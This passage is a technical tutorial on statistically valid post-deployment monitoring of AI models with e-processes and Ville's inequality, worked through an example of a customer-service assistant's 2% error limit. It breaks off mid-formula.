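# Monitoring deployed AI models with e-processes, and combining evidence from query, session and daily logs

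## The monitoring problem and the statistics it needs

Monitoring a deployed AI model means checking whether it still performs as well as its operator says. Users change, their questions change, and the provider may swap the model behind the same product, so a good test result from before release can go out of date. An e-process is a running number that measures the evidence against a claim, such as "this model errs on at most 2% of queries". Its error guarantee holds however often someone checks the number and whenever they stop. Jean Ville worked out the underlying mathematics in 1939 as a theory of gambling. Statisticians made little use of it until around 2017, as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

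Take an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its operator has set a limit of 2% wrong answers and fears that the rate has risen, or will rise, to 4%. Reviewers check 400 answers a day and label each one right or wrong. The operator will accept a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The labels end up in three records:

| Record | What one row holds | When the row appears |
|---|---|---|
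| Query log | one labelled query, right or wrong | as soon as the label arrives |
| Session log | one conversation: its labelled queries and how many were wrong | when the session closes |
| Daily totals | one day: 400 labelled queries and how many were wrong | at midnight |

The assistant makes an average of 8 errors a day at the limit and 16 at the feared rate. In either case, the daily count can be three or four errors higher or lower by chance. A day with 12 errors could therefore come from a sound assistant or a failing one, so the operator has to add up evidence over time.

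Few operators do this systematically, at least in healthcare, where researchers have looked. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call existing approaches to monitoring clinical AI "manual, sporadic, and reactive". They cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That review, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues' *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), in fact counted prospective studies for post-market surveillance, a narrower category than plans, and found them in 62 of the public approval summaries for 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. A manufacturer may have a plan that its summary leaves out, so the true share could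 be higher. The FDA's expectations have since changed, and its 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, states that "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Monitoring also has more to catch because evidence from before release is often thin, as a study of public registries up to December 2025 reports in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

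Dolin and colleagues deal only with predictive models, such as those that score a patient's risk. More things can shift with language models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists the prompts, the user population, the retrieved documents, model updates and hostile patterns of use.

### Why a test repeated every day fails

Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as hypothesis testing. One of their proposals, like the running example, is to test whether performance still meets a fixed specification. The tests they tabulate, from the t-test to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, each make a single comparison, so they don't account for an operator repeating the test every morning.

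Suppose the operator tests the 2% claim on all the labels so far, using the usual one-sided test at the 5% level. By day 30 there are 12,000 labels. A model that errs at exactly 2% makes 240 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, and the test rejects the claim at 266 errors or more. If the operator tests only on day 30, such a model causes a false alarm about one time in twenty.

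But the operator checks the error count every day, starting on day 1. The count's distance from its expected value, in standard deviations, fluctuates from day to day, while the threshold stays at 1.645. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that this distance will eventually cross any fixed threshold and raise a false alarm. Testing each day's 400 labels separately brings the false alarm sooner. Those tests are independent, so if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, after two weeks and 79% after thirty days.

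*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains why repeatedly checking a p-value is misleading. A p-value is the probability, if the claim being tested is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the claim is true, the p-value at any fixed sample size is 5% or lower with probability at most 5%. This guarantee does not cover someone who watches the data and stops at the first small p-value, because their sample size depends on the data. If they can keep collecting data indefinitely, the probability that they eventually see a small p-value is typically 1, even when the claim is true. Statisticians have complained about the practice since the 1940s, and Anscombe named it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *E-Values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a trial with a target false positive rate of 2.5% and found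 that, even with only 20 looks at the data, uncorrected rules gave false positives 13–15% of the time.

The standard solution in clinical trials is to plan the looks at the data in advance and divide the permitted error among them. This works better than an e-process when the schedule is fixed. In Sokolova and Sokolov's trial, with 20 planned looks, the planned method detected a real effect 86% of the time and the e-process 72%. The e-process did better when they simulated continuous monitoring. A deployed assistant is closer to the continuous case, since nobody knows at release how long it will run or when a complaint will lead an engineer to check the dashboard. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes deployed systems in general as gathering data all the time, while people may stop, audit or update them at any moment.

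So the guarantee has to cover the whole life of the deployment. If the error rate stays within 2%, the probability that the alarm *ever* goes off must be at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every query, stops early, or continues because the results look interesting.

### Betting against the claim

The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test. For the assistant, it can be that the next labelled answer has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, whatever has happened so far. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) sets up online monitoring in much the same form, with a model's expected loss instead of the error rate and a safety threshold instead of the 2%. The null hypothesis is true whether the error rate stays at 2%, stays at 1%, or varies without exceeding the limit, and a test has to be safe in all of these cases.

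Now imagine a sceptic who thinks the claim is false and bets against it. She starts with 1 unit of money. Before each labelled query she puts everything she has on a bet that multiplies her stake by 2 if the answer is wrong and by 0.96/0.98, about 0.98, if it is right. These factors compare the feared rate with the limit: an error is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, and a correct answer slightly less likely. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the bet is fair, because the stake grows on average by a factor of

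0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1.

If the true rate is 1%, she loses about 1% per bet on average. If it is 4%, she gains about 2%.

The factor from one query is an *e-value*, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The factors multiply because the sceptic reinvests her winnings. If the first day has k errors, she ends it with a wealth of 2ᵏ × (0.96/0.98)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, which is 0.08 for 8 errors, 1.4 for 12 and 24 for 16. Her wealth after a whole day is also an e-value.

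Followed from query to query, her wealth is a *test martingale*. It starts at 1 and can never become negative, and if the null hypothesis is true then, given everything up to query t − 1, her expected wealth after query t is no more than she has already. (Strictly, "martingale" means that the two are equal, as they are at a rate of exactly 2%. Where the sceptic can lose on average, the textbooks say "supermartingale". The distinction makes no difference to the alarm.)

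Nobody can expect to get rich by betting at odds that are fair or worse, so a sceptic who has turned 1 into 24 has either been lucky or found that the claim is false. The size of her fortune measures how lucky she would have to be if the claim were true. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposed replacing p-values with the outcomes of such bets, arguing that p-values are too complicated to explain to a wide audience. Shafer also points out, in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), that a valid p-value for an opportunistic search requires a complete plan of what the researcher would have done in every case, whereas a bettor can change direction at will, as long as she fixes each bet before she sees the result and risks no more than the capital left from earlier bets.

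### What an observer knows, and when to stop

Mathematicians make "before she sees the result" precise with a *filtration*, the record of what an observer knows at each moment. The query log generates one. After t queries the log contains the labels X₁, …, X_t, and 𝓕_t is the collection of all events that those labels determine, such as "at least five errors so far". The log keeps every label, so each 𝓕_t contains the one before it. A filtration can also include more than labels. The one Xie proposes for language models includes every prompt, response and piece of user feedback.

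A *stopping time* is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only what the filtration contains by then. Examples are midnight on day 10, the first moment the sceptic's wealth reaches 20, the first run of three wrong answers, and the moment a manager reading the query log decides to stop. The last error of the month is not a stopping time, because when it happens nobody can tell whether another will follow.

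With these two ideas the central definition takes one line. An *e-process* is a sequence of nonnegative numbers M₀, M₁, M₂, …, each computable from the filtration at its own time, such that

E[M_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ,

in every case that the null hypothesis allows. In words, it is an e-value whenever one stops. Statisticians call a procedure *anytime-valid* if its guarantee holds at every stopping time of a stated filtration.

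The sceptic's wealth qualifies. Stopping means placing no more bets, so if no single bet favours her, no stopping rule can make the whole game favour her. Doob's optional stopping theorem is the formal version of this argument. It usually requires restrictions on the stopping rule, but Ramdas and Wang note that none are needed here because wealth cannot go below zero.

E-processes also exist where this kind of betting fails. Some null hypotheses are so broad that any bet which is safe in all the cases they allow can never make money. One such hypothesis, which matters for detecting drift, is that the order of the observations carries no information. Ramdas and colleagues describe how to get around this by letting many bettors play at once on the same data, each against a single version of the null hypothesis, and recording the lowest wealth among them. The result is an e-process, though it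 need not be a test martingale.

### Ville's inequality and the threshold of 20

To monitor a model with an e-process M, we raise an alarm when M reaches 1/α. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most α, by Ville's inequality.

The proof is short. Choose any horizon of n queries. Let σ be the first moment at which M reaches 1/α, or n if that has not happened by then. This rule uses only the past, so σ is a stopping time and E[M_σ] ≤ 1. If M reaches the threshold by query n, then M_σ is at least 1/α; if not, M_σ is at least 0. Therefore

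1 ≥ E[M_σ] ≥ (1/α) × P(M reaches 1/α by query n).

Multiplying by α shows that this probability is at most α. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds when the monitoring never ends.

For α = 0.05 the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. A sceptic who starts with 1 and stops at 20 would profit on average if they reached 20 more than one time in twenty, and the odds prevent that when the null hypothesis is true. In the running example, a first day with 16 errors ends above the threshold, while one with 12 stays well below it.

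The actual false-alarm probability is somewhat below 5%. The sceptic's wealth rises only when a wrong answer doubles it, so it typically jumps past 20 to a value below 40. The proof counts her wealth at an alarm as exactly 20. Because her expected wealth is capped, this overshoot means that false alarms must be less likely than the proof's bound. If the true rate of wrong answers is under 2%, she also loses money on average, which makes a false alarm rarer still. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) has a separate term for that expected loss and shows that 1/α is a conservative threshold for any finite run. Ramdas and colleagues regard the effect of overshoot as minor in practice.

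### Raising an alarm and reporting the evidence

The operator can trigger an alarm the first time M reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a model within its limit sets off the alarm with probability at most 5%. The values M takes after that do not affect this probability.

The operator can also report the current value. A note in an incident file might read "evidence against the 2% claim on Thursday afternoon: 6.5". The figure doesn't trigger any action, but if the model is within its limit, it averages at most 1, whatever rule decides when people write such notes. Ramdas and colleagues regard e-processes as measures of evidence that need no threshold. Because of the bound on the average, the average of two e-values is also an e-value, even when both come from the same data, and a team that takes over the monitoring can use the reported value as its starting stake.

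The statistic to use for the alarm is a *p-process*, a sequence of p-values that is valid at every stopping time τ, so that P(p_τ ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1. Dividing 1 by the running maximum of an e-process, the largest value it has reached so far, gives a p-process. Suppose the e-process peaks at 24 on Monday and falls to 3 by Wednesday. The p-process is 1/24, about 0.042, on both days, so the 5% alarm is still justified on Wednesday, but the evidence to report that day is the e-process's current value of 3.

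It would be wrong to report Monday's 24 on Wednesday as the current value. Choe and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that the running maximum is generally not an e-process, and that its expected value can grow without limit even when the null hypothesis is true. Their paper studies evidence from different records in general. Its experiments use simulated sequences, financial returns and forecasts rather than logs from AI systems, but its definitions apply to any data that arrive in order.

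### Every guarantee belongs to a record

The definition of an e-process refers to "every stopping time", and the filtration determines which times qualify as stopping times. We can compute the daily totals from the assistant's query log, but we can't recover the log from the totals, because a total of 8 errors in 400 queries fits about 15 quadrillion different query logs. The daily totals therefore generate a *coarse* filtration contained in the *fine* one generated by the query log. The session log's filtration lies between them, as long as no session runs past midnight.

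A coarser record permits fewer stopping rules. Someone with only the daily totals can stop at the end of the first day with more than 15 errors, but not at 11.40 in the morning after three wrong answers in a row. If an e-process is valid for the daily totals, its guarantee covers the first rule but, in general, not the second.

The gap can be large even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a dashboard calculates the sceptic's wealth from daily totals, so it shows 1 throughout the first day and changes at midnight. An analyst with access to the query log counts the errors among the first 200 answers. If there are five or fewer, the sceptic is losing, and the analyst stops at noon and reports 1. If there are six or more, the analyst waits and reports the midnight figure. Suppose the model errs at exactly 2%, independently from query to query. The analyst then stops at noon with probability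 0.79, which adds 0.79 to the average report, and the cases where the analyst waits add another 0.81. The reported evidence averages 1.60, when a valid figure may average at most 1. An alarm at 20 remains valid, because reading the morning's answers cannot change whether the midnight figure reaches 20.

Choe and Ramdas show the same failure in an established method. They generated 10,000 random sequences of zeros and ones, with each entry independent and equal to one 30% of the time. They then tested the true claim that the entries were independent and identically distributed, using a conformal test martingale. This method scores how unusual each new observation is compared with earlier ones and bets on those scores. It is valid only in the coarse filtration of the scores. They stopped each run at the first five zeros in a row, a pattern that an observer can see in the raw data but cannot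 in general recover from the scores. At that point, the martingale averaged 1.39, while an e-process valid for the raw data averaged 0.25 under the same stopping rule.

Records are sometimes coarse by design. Ramdas and colleagues explain that discarding information can make a bet possible. When testing the claim that order carries no information, a bettor who sees everything has no useful bet, but one who sees less can have a good one. Because the evidence depends on who saw what, Sokolova and Sokolov advise trial teams to document the filtration explicitly, including the information available at each interim look and the decisions that the rules allowed it to influence. An operator with a dashboard and an open query log needs to do the same. Forbidding analysts to read the query log would restore the guarantee, but Choe and Ramdas consider a ban on looking at the data impractical. They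 instead offer *lifting*, which makes coarse evidence valid at the stopping times of a finer record but weakens it somewhat.

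## Stating a claim that every log can test

Lifting settles when someone may read a piece of evidence. It does not settle which claim the evidence counts against, and two logs can hold sound evidence against two different claims. "The model is still fine" can mean at least five things. To write them down, let X_t be 1 if the t-th labelled answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let

p_t = P(X_t = 1 | 𝓕_{t−1})

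be the probability of an error at query t, given everything in the query log before it. The limit is ε, here 0.02.

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Per-query limit | p_t ≤ ε for every t |
| Running-average limit | (p₁ + … + p_t)/t ≤ ε for every t |
| No worse than before release | (p₁ + … + p_t)/t ≤ R₀ + d for every t, where R₀ is the error rate before release and d a tolerance |
| Exchangeability | the records Z₁, …, Z_n of the first n queries have the same joint distribution in every order, for every n |
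| Calibration | among answers given with confidence c, a share c is right, for every c |

### A limit on every answer, or on the average

The sceptic in the running example bets against the per-query limit. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the same claim for any loss between 0 and 1, without assuming that the observations are independent or that the data shift in any particular way. A rejection means that the chance of an error was above 2% at some query so far, though the model may still be well under 2% overall.

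Choe and Ramdas's earlier paper *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives an example of this problem, in which a forecaster is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A good test will reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, which is correct but confusing. Suppose the assistant similarly errs on 0.5% of answers from Monday to Saturday and on 5% on Sundays, when different customers write in, so that its average error rate is 1.1%. A sceptic who bets only on Sundays turns 1 into 415 on a Sunday with the expected 20 errors, far past the alarm threshold. That alarm is right if the assistant tells patients how much medicine to take, because good answers on other days do not make up for dangerous ones on Sundays. It is misleading if the assistant recommends films and the manager only wants to know whether its error rate is over 2% in general.

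The running-average limit suits the second case, or a contract that provides refunds if more than 2% of answers since launch are wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) call this average the running risk in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Rejecting the claim shows that the average passed the limit at some point, though it may have fallen back below it since.

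A running average is slow to reflect a change because it still includes all the earlier data. Suppose the assistant errs at 1% for 100 days and then at 4%. The running average takes another 50 days to reach the 2% limit, and in those 50 days reviewers log about 800 errors where the limit would have allowed 400. The claim that the average is within the limit remains true throughout, so a valid test must have at least a 95% chance of raising no alarm. Timans and colleagues monitor the risk at each moment instead. They point out that the running risk can be recovered from the momentary risks but not the other way round.

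If a sceptic makes the same bet on every query, her wealth is an e-process for the running-average limit as well as the per-query limit, because her expected gain on a query with a 3% chance of error cannot outweigh her expected loss on one with a 1% chance. She has to vary her stake to profit from bad Sundays, and her wealth is then, in general, evidence against the per-query limit only.

### Worse than before release

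Some deployments have no natural limit for the error rate. A hospital may accept a scan classifier that misses 8% of tumours because no better one exists, and only want to know whether it does worse on the hospital's own patients than in the tests that justified buying it. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the error rate has risen by more than a set tolerance, and they also offer a version with a ratio, such as "no more than 1.5 times the old error rate". *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the version with a tolerance, including for a language model whose answers a second model judges.

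Nobody knows R₀ exactly, so Podkopaev and Ramdas put an upper confidence bound on it and raise the alarm only when a lower bound on the live risk exceeds that upper bound plus the tolerance. Either bound can be wrong, so they split the permitted false-alarm probability between the two, typically in half. An operator who split 5% this way with an e-process would have 2.5% left for the monitoring and would need a threshold of 40 instead of 20. The pre-release test also has to be large, because a small test puts the upper bound on R₀ well above the measured error rate. If 20 of 1,000 test answers were wrong, the measured rate is 2% but the upper bound is about 3.1%, and even with no tolerance the operator can raise the alarm only on evidence that the live rate is above 3.1%.

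This claim can mislead in both directions about the assistant. If its error rate was 0.3% before release and is 1% now, a test with a tolerance of half a percentage point will eventually reject the claim, although the assistant is well within its limit. If the rate has stayed at 5% since before release, the claim is true even though the assistant is failing. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model is known to perform satisfactorily under pre-deployment conditions, and the claim is worth testing only where someone has checked that.

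### Exchangeability and harmless drift

Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one fixed source. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) constructs an e-process for this claim, and conformal test martingales are another way to gather evidence against it. A rejection shows that something changed or that the observations depend on one another, but not whether the model got worse.

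Suppose the assistant gets 1% of billing questions wrong and 1.8% of technical ones, and technical questions grow from 10% to 60% of the traffic. The data are no longer exchangeable, but the error rate only rises from 1.08% to 1.48%, which is still well below the assistant's limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas found similarly harmless shifts in images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested whether its error rate rose by ten percentage points on digits they had blurred, moved sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks like the mildest of the three changes.

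A test of exchangeability can also miss a harmful error rate, which is a worse failure. If an assistant errs on 4% of queries from its first day, independently from query to query, its data are exchangeable and the test has nothing to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier whose inputs had shifted before monitoring began, lowering its accuracy by more than ten points. Conformal test martingales did not grow, which is the correct behavior when their null hypothesis is true. When the first 100 observations came from the original source, the martingales detected the shift in only a small fraction of the 50 runs. In two further simulations, they behaved much the same under slow harmful drift as under slow harmless drift.

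Exchangeability is the right claim to test when the operator wants to detect any change at all. For example, an operator who rents a model could send it questions drawn at random each day from a fixed pool and record the answers. Because the pool and the sampling method stay the same, a rejection points to a change in the model or in how the operator records its answers. Live customer traffic changes with the season and the day of the week, so a rejection there is close to inevitable and the operator learns little from it.

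### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) turns a standard calibration check for forecasts of a number into a sequential test. The check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that a forecast gave to values up to the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1, so that, for example, one outcome in ten falls below the forecast's 10th percentile.

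Inflation forecasts are a good use for it, because anyone who plans around a 10% chance of high inflation needs that 10% to be right. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies e-values to these forecasts. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since a forecaster who always quotes the long-run spread of inflation can be calibrated and tell nobody anything new. The paper describes the forecaster's goal as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows, meaning the narrowest distributions that are still calibrated.

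Calibration would be the wrong claim to test for the assistant if customers see only its answers. An assistant that states 99.9% confidence and is right 99% of the time is overconfident but within its limit, while one that states 70% and is right 70% of the time is calibrated but gets three answers in ten wrong. Using the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) as the loss doesn't isolate calibration. Podkopaev and Ramdas write its expected value as calibration error minus sharpness plus the intrinsic uncertainty of the outcomes, so the score can rise because the questions got harder.

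*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests the weaker claim that the PITs keep the same distribution, whatever it is. A model that has always been overconfident to the same degree passes, but one that becomes better calibrated can set off the alarm, so Farran suggests comparing histograms of the PITs to see whether calibration improved or worsened. The method can detect a model becoming overconfident while its accuracy stays the same, which an error count would miss.

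### Which claims imply others

The per-query limit implies the running-average limit, because an average of numbers that are all at most 2% is at most 2%. The converse is false, as the Sunday example shows. "No worse than before release" implies the running-average limit only if R₀ + d is at most ε, as with a 1% error rate before release and a tolerance of one point. Neither exchangeability nor calibration implies either limit, and neither limit implies exchangeability or calibration. PITs that are uniform whatever came before are also stable, as Farran's claim requires, but stable PITs need not be uniform. If the data are exchangeable and the model is frozen, the order of the PITs carries no information. This can also be true when the data are not exchangeable, for example when customers' questions change but the model's confidence remains just as reliable.

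An e-process for the running-average limit is also valid evidence against the per-query limit, because the running-average limit allows every case that the per-query limit allows. The 415 from a bad Sunday is evidence against only the per-query limit.

### One claim for all the logs

Suppose M comes from the query log, N comes from the daily log, and the operator has already lifted N, so that both are e-processes in the query log's filtration. The operator averages them with equal weights. At any stopping time τ,

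E[½M_τ + ½N_τ] = ½E[M_τ] + ½E[N_τ] ≤ ½ + ½ = 1,

but the last step needs both expectations to be at most 1. If M tests a claim H1 and N tests a different claim H2, that is certain only when H1 and H2 are both true. The average therefore tests the claim "H1 and H2 both hold", which statisticians call the intersection of the two.

Let H1 be the 2% limit and H2 the claim that the daily error counts are exchangeable. Suppose the assistant's error rate then falls from 1.5% to 0.7%. H2 is false, so N rises to 60 while M falls to 0.4, and their average of 30.2 sets off the alarm because the assistant improved. It is correct to reject the claim that both hypotheses hold, but a report that the assistant had broken its limit would be false, and the 5% guarantee does not cover that report. Choe and Ramdas give an example in which the goal is to test an intersection. They compare two weather forecasters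 who predict several days ahead, and test whether the first is no better than the second on both odd and even days. Their combined e-process can grow large if the claim fails on either set of days.

An operator who wants to test two claims can still find out which one failed. The operator names a claim as false only when the average and that claim's own e-process have both reached 20. This keeps the probability of wrongly naming a true claim to at most 5%. If both claims are true, the average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and if only one is true, its own e-process has at most that chance.

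A single verdict on the 2% limit requires every component to be valid for that limit. The per-query limit can be tested with the daily log as well as the query log, because it implies that a day's 400 labelled answers contain at most 8 errors on average, whatever happened on earlier days. The day affects the sceptic's wealth at midnight only through the number of errors. The daily log is less sensitive because it cannot reveal an hour with a high error rate if the rest of the day offsets it, but any evidence it provides counts against the same claim.

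In session logs, the average share of wrong answers can exceed the per-query limit even when every answer's chance of being wrong is within it. Suppose the limit is 2%, each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and every customer leaves after the first wrong answer. The share of wrong answers in a session then averages 8%, because a session that fails on its first answer has a share of 100%. A test of "the average session has at most 2% wrong answers" would therefore reject that claim. The per-query limit does imply that the expected number of errors in a session is at most 2% of the expected number of labelled answers, so a session test should start from those two counts.

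### What to fix before monitoring starts

All of this has to be settled before the first label arrives. For the assistant, the choices could be:

| Choice | For the assistant |
|---|---|
| Loss | 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, as human reviewers judge it |
| Limit | 2% for every labelled answer, given everything before it |
| Unit | one query, which reviewers pick at random from the day's traffic |
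| False-alarm level | 5% over the whole deployment, so an alarm at 20 |
| Weights | one half for the query log and one half for the daily log |
| Action on alarm | send customers to human staff until engineers find the cause |

The loss needs an upper bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that with an unbounded loss, and no further assumptions, nobody can tell how far the measured risk is from the true one, so an operator who counts the cost of errors in money has to cap it. The definition of the loss also includes who labels the answers. Zhang and colleagues use a model's judgements for most queries and correct the model's bias with a small set of true labels. An operator who replaced the reviewers with a model halfway through, without that correction, would be testing a new claim with evidence gathered for the old one. The choice of unit includes how reviewers pick the queries, since a sample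 of complaints is weak evidence about the answers nobody complained about.

The false-alarm level should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* derives the threshold that minimises expected loss when the evidence is a likelihood ratio, as the sceptic's wealth is for 4% against 2%. This threshold is the prior odds that the claim is true, multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a missed failure. It is 20 for an operator who thinks the assistant is four times as likely to be sound as failing, and a false alarm is five times as harmful as a missed failure. If a missed failure is instead twice as harmful as a false alarm, the same odds give a threshold of 2, and Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false alarm only to 50%. The operator has to decide whether minimising expected loss matters more than keeping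 that limit at 5%.

Choe and Ramdas recommend equal weights unless there is a reason beforehand to trust one source more, in which case the operator must fix the weights in advance. Choosing them afterwards would let the operator put all the weight on the largest e-value. If two independent e-values are each 2 or 0 with equal probability, each averages 1, but the larger of the two averages 1.5.

The action determines which claim is worth testing. Zhang and colleagues consider stopping the deployment and retraining or replacing the model, and Timans and colleagues mention halting a production line. Few operators would take such steps merely because customers had started asking different questions. That is a reason to tie these actions to the error limit and let evidence against exchangeability trigger a smaller response, such as a closer look at the log. If the action is to install a new model,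 the operator also has to decide whether the 5% covers each model separately or all of them together.

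## Testing the error rate from per-query logs

The query log supports the quickest test of the 2% limit, because the sceptic can bet on each label as it arrives. Her wealth after t labelled answers is

M_t = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − ε)),

where ε is the limit and λ_i is the size of her bet on answer i. X_i can be 0 or 1, as for the assistant, or any loss in between, such as 0.5 for an answer that is half right. The bet on 4% that she has made so far, which multiplies her wealth by 2 or by 0.9796, is λ = 1/0.98, about 1.02. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, use this product to draw conclusions about the mean of any data that lie between fixed bounds.

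### Which bets are valid

Her wealth must never become negative. Since X_t is at least 0, the factor for answer t is at least 1 − λ_tε, so λ_t can be at most 1/ε, which is 50 for the assistant. If λ_t is 50, she stakes all her wealth, and the first correct answer reduces it to zero, where it stays.

Her wealth must also not grow on average while the claim is true. Suppose she chooses λ_t using only the first t − 1 labels. Then she knows both M_{t−1} and λ_t before X_t arrives, and

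E[M_t | 𝓕_{t−1}] = M_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(p_t − ε)) ≤ M_{t−1},

because p_t is at most ε under the per-query limit and λ_t is at least 0. So M is a test martingale, and an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. The argument does not require the answers to be independent or the error rate to be constant. It does rule out negative bets, which pay off when errors are rare. If the assistant errs at 1%, well within its limit, a sceptic with λ = −1 gains 1% per answer on average.

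The proof fails if she sees X_t before choosing λ_t. Suppose she sets λ_t to 1.02 when the answer is wrong and to 0 when it is right. Her wealth then doubles at every error and never falls, so the fifth error takes it to 32. An assistant that errs at exactly 2% makes its fifth error after 250 answers on average. Some ordinary habits have a similar effect. Deleting an ambiguous answer from the log after seeing that the reviewer passed it amounts to setting λ to 0 for a right answer. An analyst who finds the λ that would have produced the most wealth last month, and reports that wealth, has also chosen λ after seeing the results.

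### How long an alarm takes

Wealth multiplies, so its logarithm adds up. If the assistant errs at rate p, independently from answer to answer, the sceptic's log wealth grows on average by

p × ln(1 + λ(1 − ε)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − λε)

per answer. At a true rate of 4% and with λ = 1.02, this is 0.04 × 0.6931 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079. She needs ln 20, about 3.0, so she reaches 20 after roughly 380 answers, or a little under a day. The exact average is somewhere between 378 and 465, because her wealth at the alarm is between 20 and 40. Single runs vary widely around it, with a standard deviation of roughly 340 answers.

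The same calculation for other rates and bets gives these approximate numbers of labelled answers:

| True error rate | Bet on 3% | Bet on 4% | Half the money on each | Best fixed bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 21,900 | usually never | 27,000 | 5,100 |
| 3% | 1,350 | 3,800 | 1,620 | 1,350 |
| 4% | 470 | 380 | 410 | 380 |
| 6% | 200 | 135 | 155 | 110 |

When the true error rate is 3%, a bet on 4% takes more than nine days to detect it, while a bet tuned to 3%, which multiplies wealth by 1.5 at an error and by 0.9898 otherwise, takes three and a half. If the true rate is above the assistant's limit but below about 2.9%, the bet on 4% loses wealth in the long run. Betting on too low a rate delays detection much less. When the true rate is 4%, the bet on 3% needs only 90 more answers than the bet on 4%.

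Error rates close to the limit take a long time to detect, whichever bet is used. Halving the distance between the error rate and the limit makes the shortest possible delay nearly four times as long.

### Choosing the bets

If the sceptic knew that the true rate was q, she might try to maximise her expected wealth. That would lead her to λ = 50, and at a rate of 4% she would have a 96% chance of losing everything on the first answer. Maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth avoids this, and for right-or-wrong labels it gives

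λ = (q − ε) / (ε(1 − ε)).

She doesn't know q, but she can estimate it from earlier labels and update her bet as she goes. Timans and colleagues do this with a formula from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that works for any loss between 0 and 1. If m and v are the mean and variance of the losses so far, they bet

λ_t = (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²),

with a floor of 0 and a cap of 1/(2ε). The floor means that the sceptic stops betting while the assistant looks sound, which limits how much she loses before a late change.

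The formula is an approximation, and it gives bets that are smaller than the best bet when errors are rare. With an estimate of 4% it gives λ = 0.52, about half the best bet, and the alarm takes about 470 answers instead of 380. Smaller bets are useful early on, though, because the estimate can be too high. Four errors among the first 50 labels would suggest a rate of 8%, and a bet tuned to 8% shrinks the e-process in the long run if the true rate is 4%. Once the estimate has settled, an operator with right-or-wrong labels can use it as q in the exact formula.

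The other approach is to hedge. The sceptic divides her initial unit among several bettors, each with a fixed λ, and never moves money between them. Their total wealth is a weighted average of e-processes, so it is also an e-process. In the table, dividing the money between the bets on 3% and 4% adds little delay at either rate, and it avoids the 3,800 answers that the bet on 4% needs when the rate is 3%. With two equal shares, the total reaches 20 by the time the better bettor's share has grown 40-fold. With five, the best bettor's share may have to grow 100-fold, which raises the delay at a rate of 4% to at most about 580 answers.

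Each bettor in the mixture keeps the same bet throughout, so their total wealth is also evidence against the claim that the running average of the error rate is within the limit. This is not generally true of the wealth of a sceptic who changes their bets as the data arrive.

### Bounding the error rate

An operator may also want to know how high the error rate is. To get a lower bound, the operator can run a separate sceptic for every possible limit, all betting on the same labels, and take the smallest limit whose sceptic has never reached 20. If the true rate is a constant 3%, the bound can exceed 3% only if the sceptic betting against a 3% limit has reached 20, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. Statisticians call a series of bounds that holds at all times at once a *confidence sequence*.

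Podkopaev and Ramdas compare such a lower bound on the live error rate with an upper bound on the rate before release. In their main simulation, they had 1,000 labelled examples from before release, and the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. They also allowed a tolerance of 5 points, so the live lower bound had to be about 7.5 points above the old measured rate to raise an alarm. An operator with a fixed limit of 2% can compare the lower bound with that limit directly and use the whole 5% false-alarm probability for live monitoring.

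The usual betting bounds adapt their bets to the data and assume a constant error rate. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound from another e-process. For a fixed λ between 0 and 1 it is

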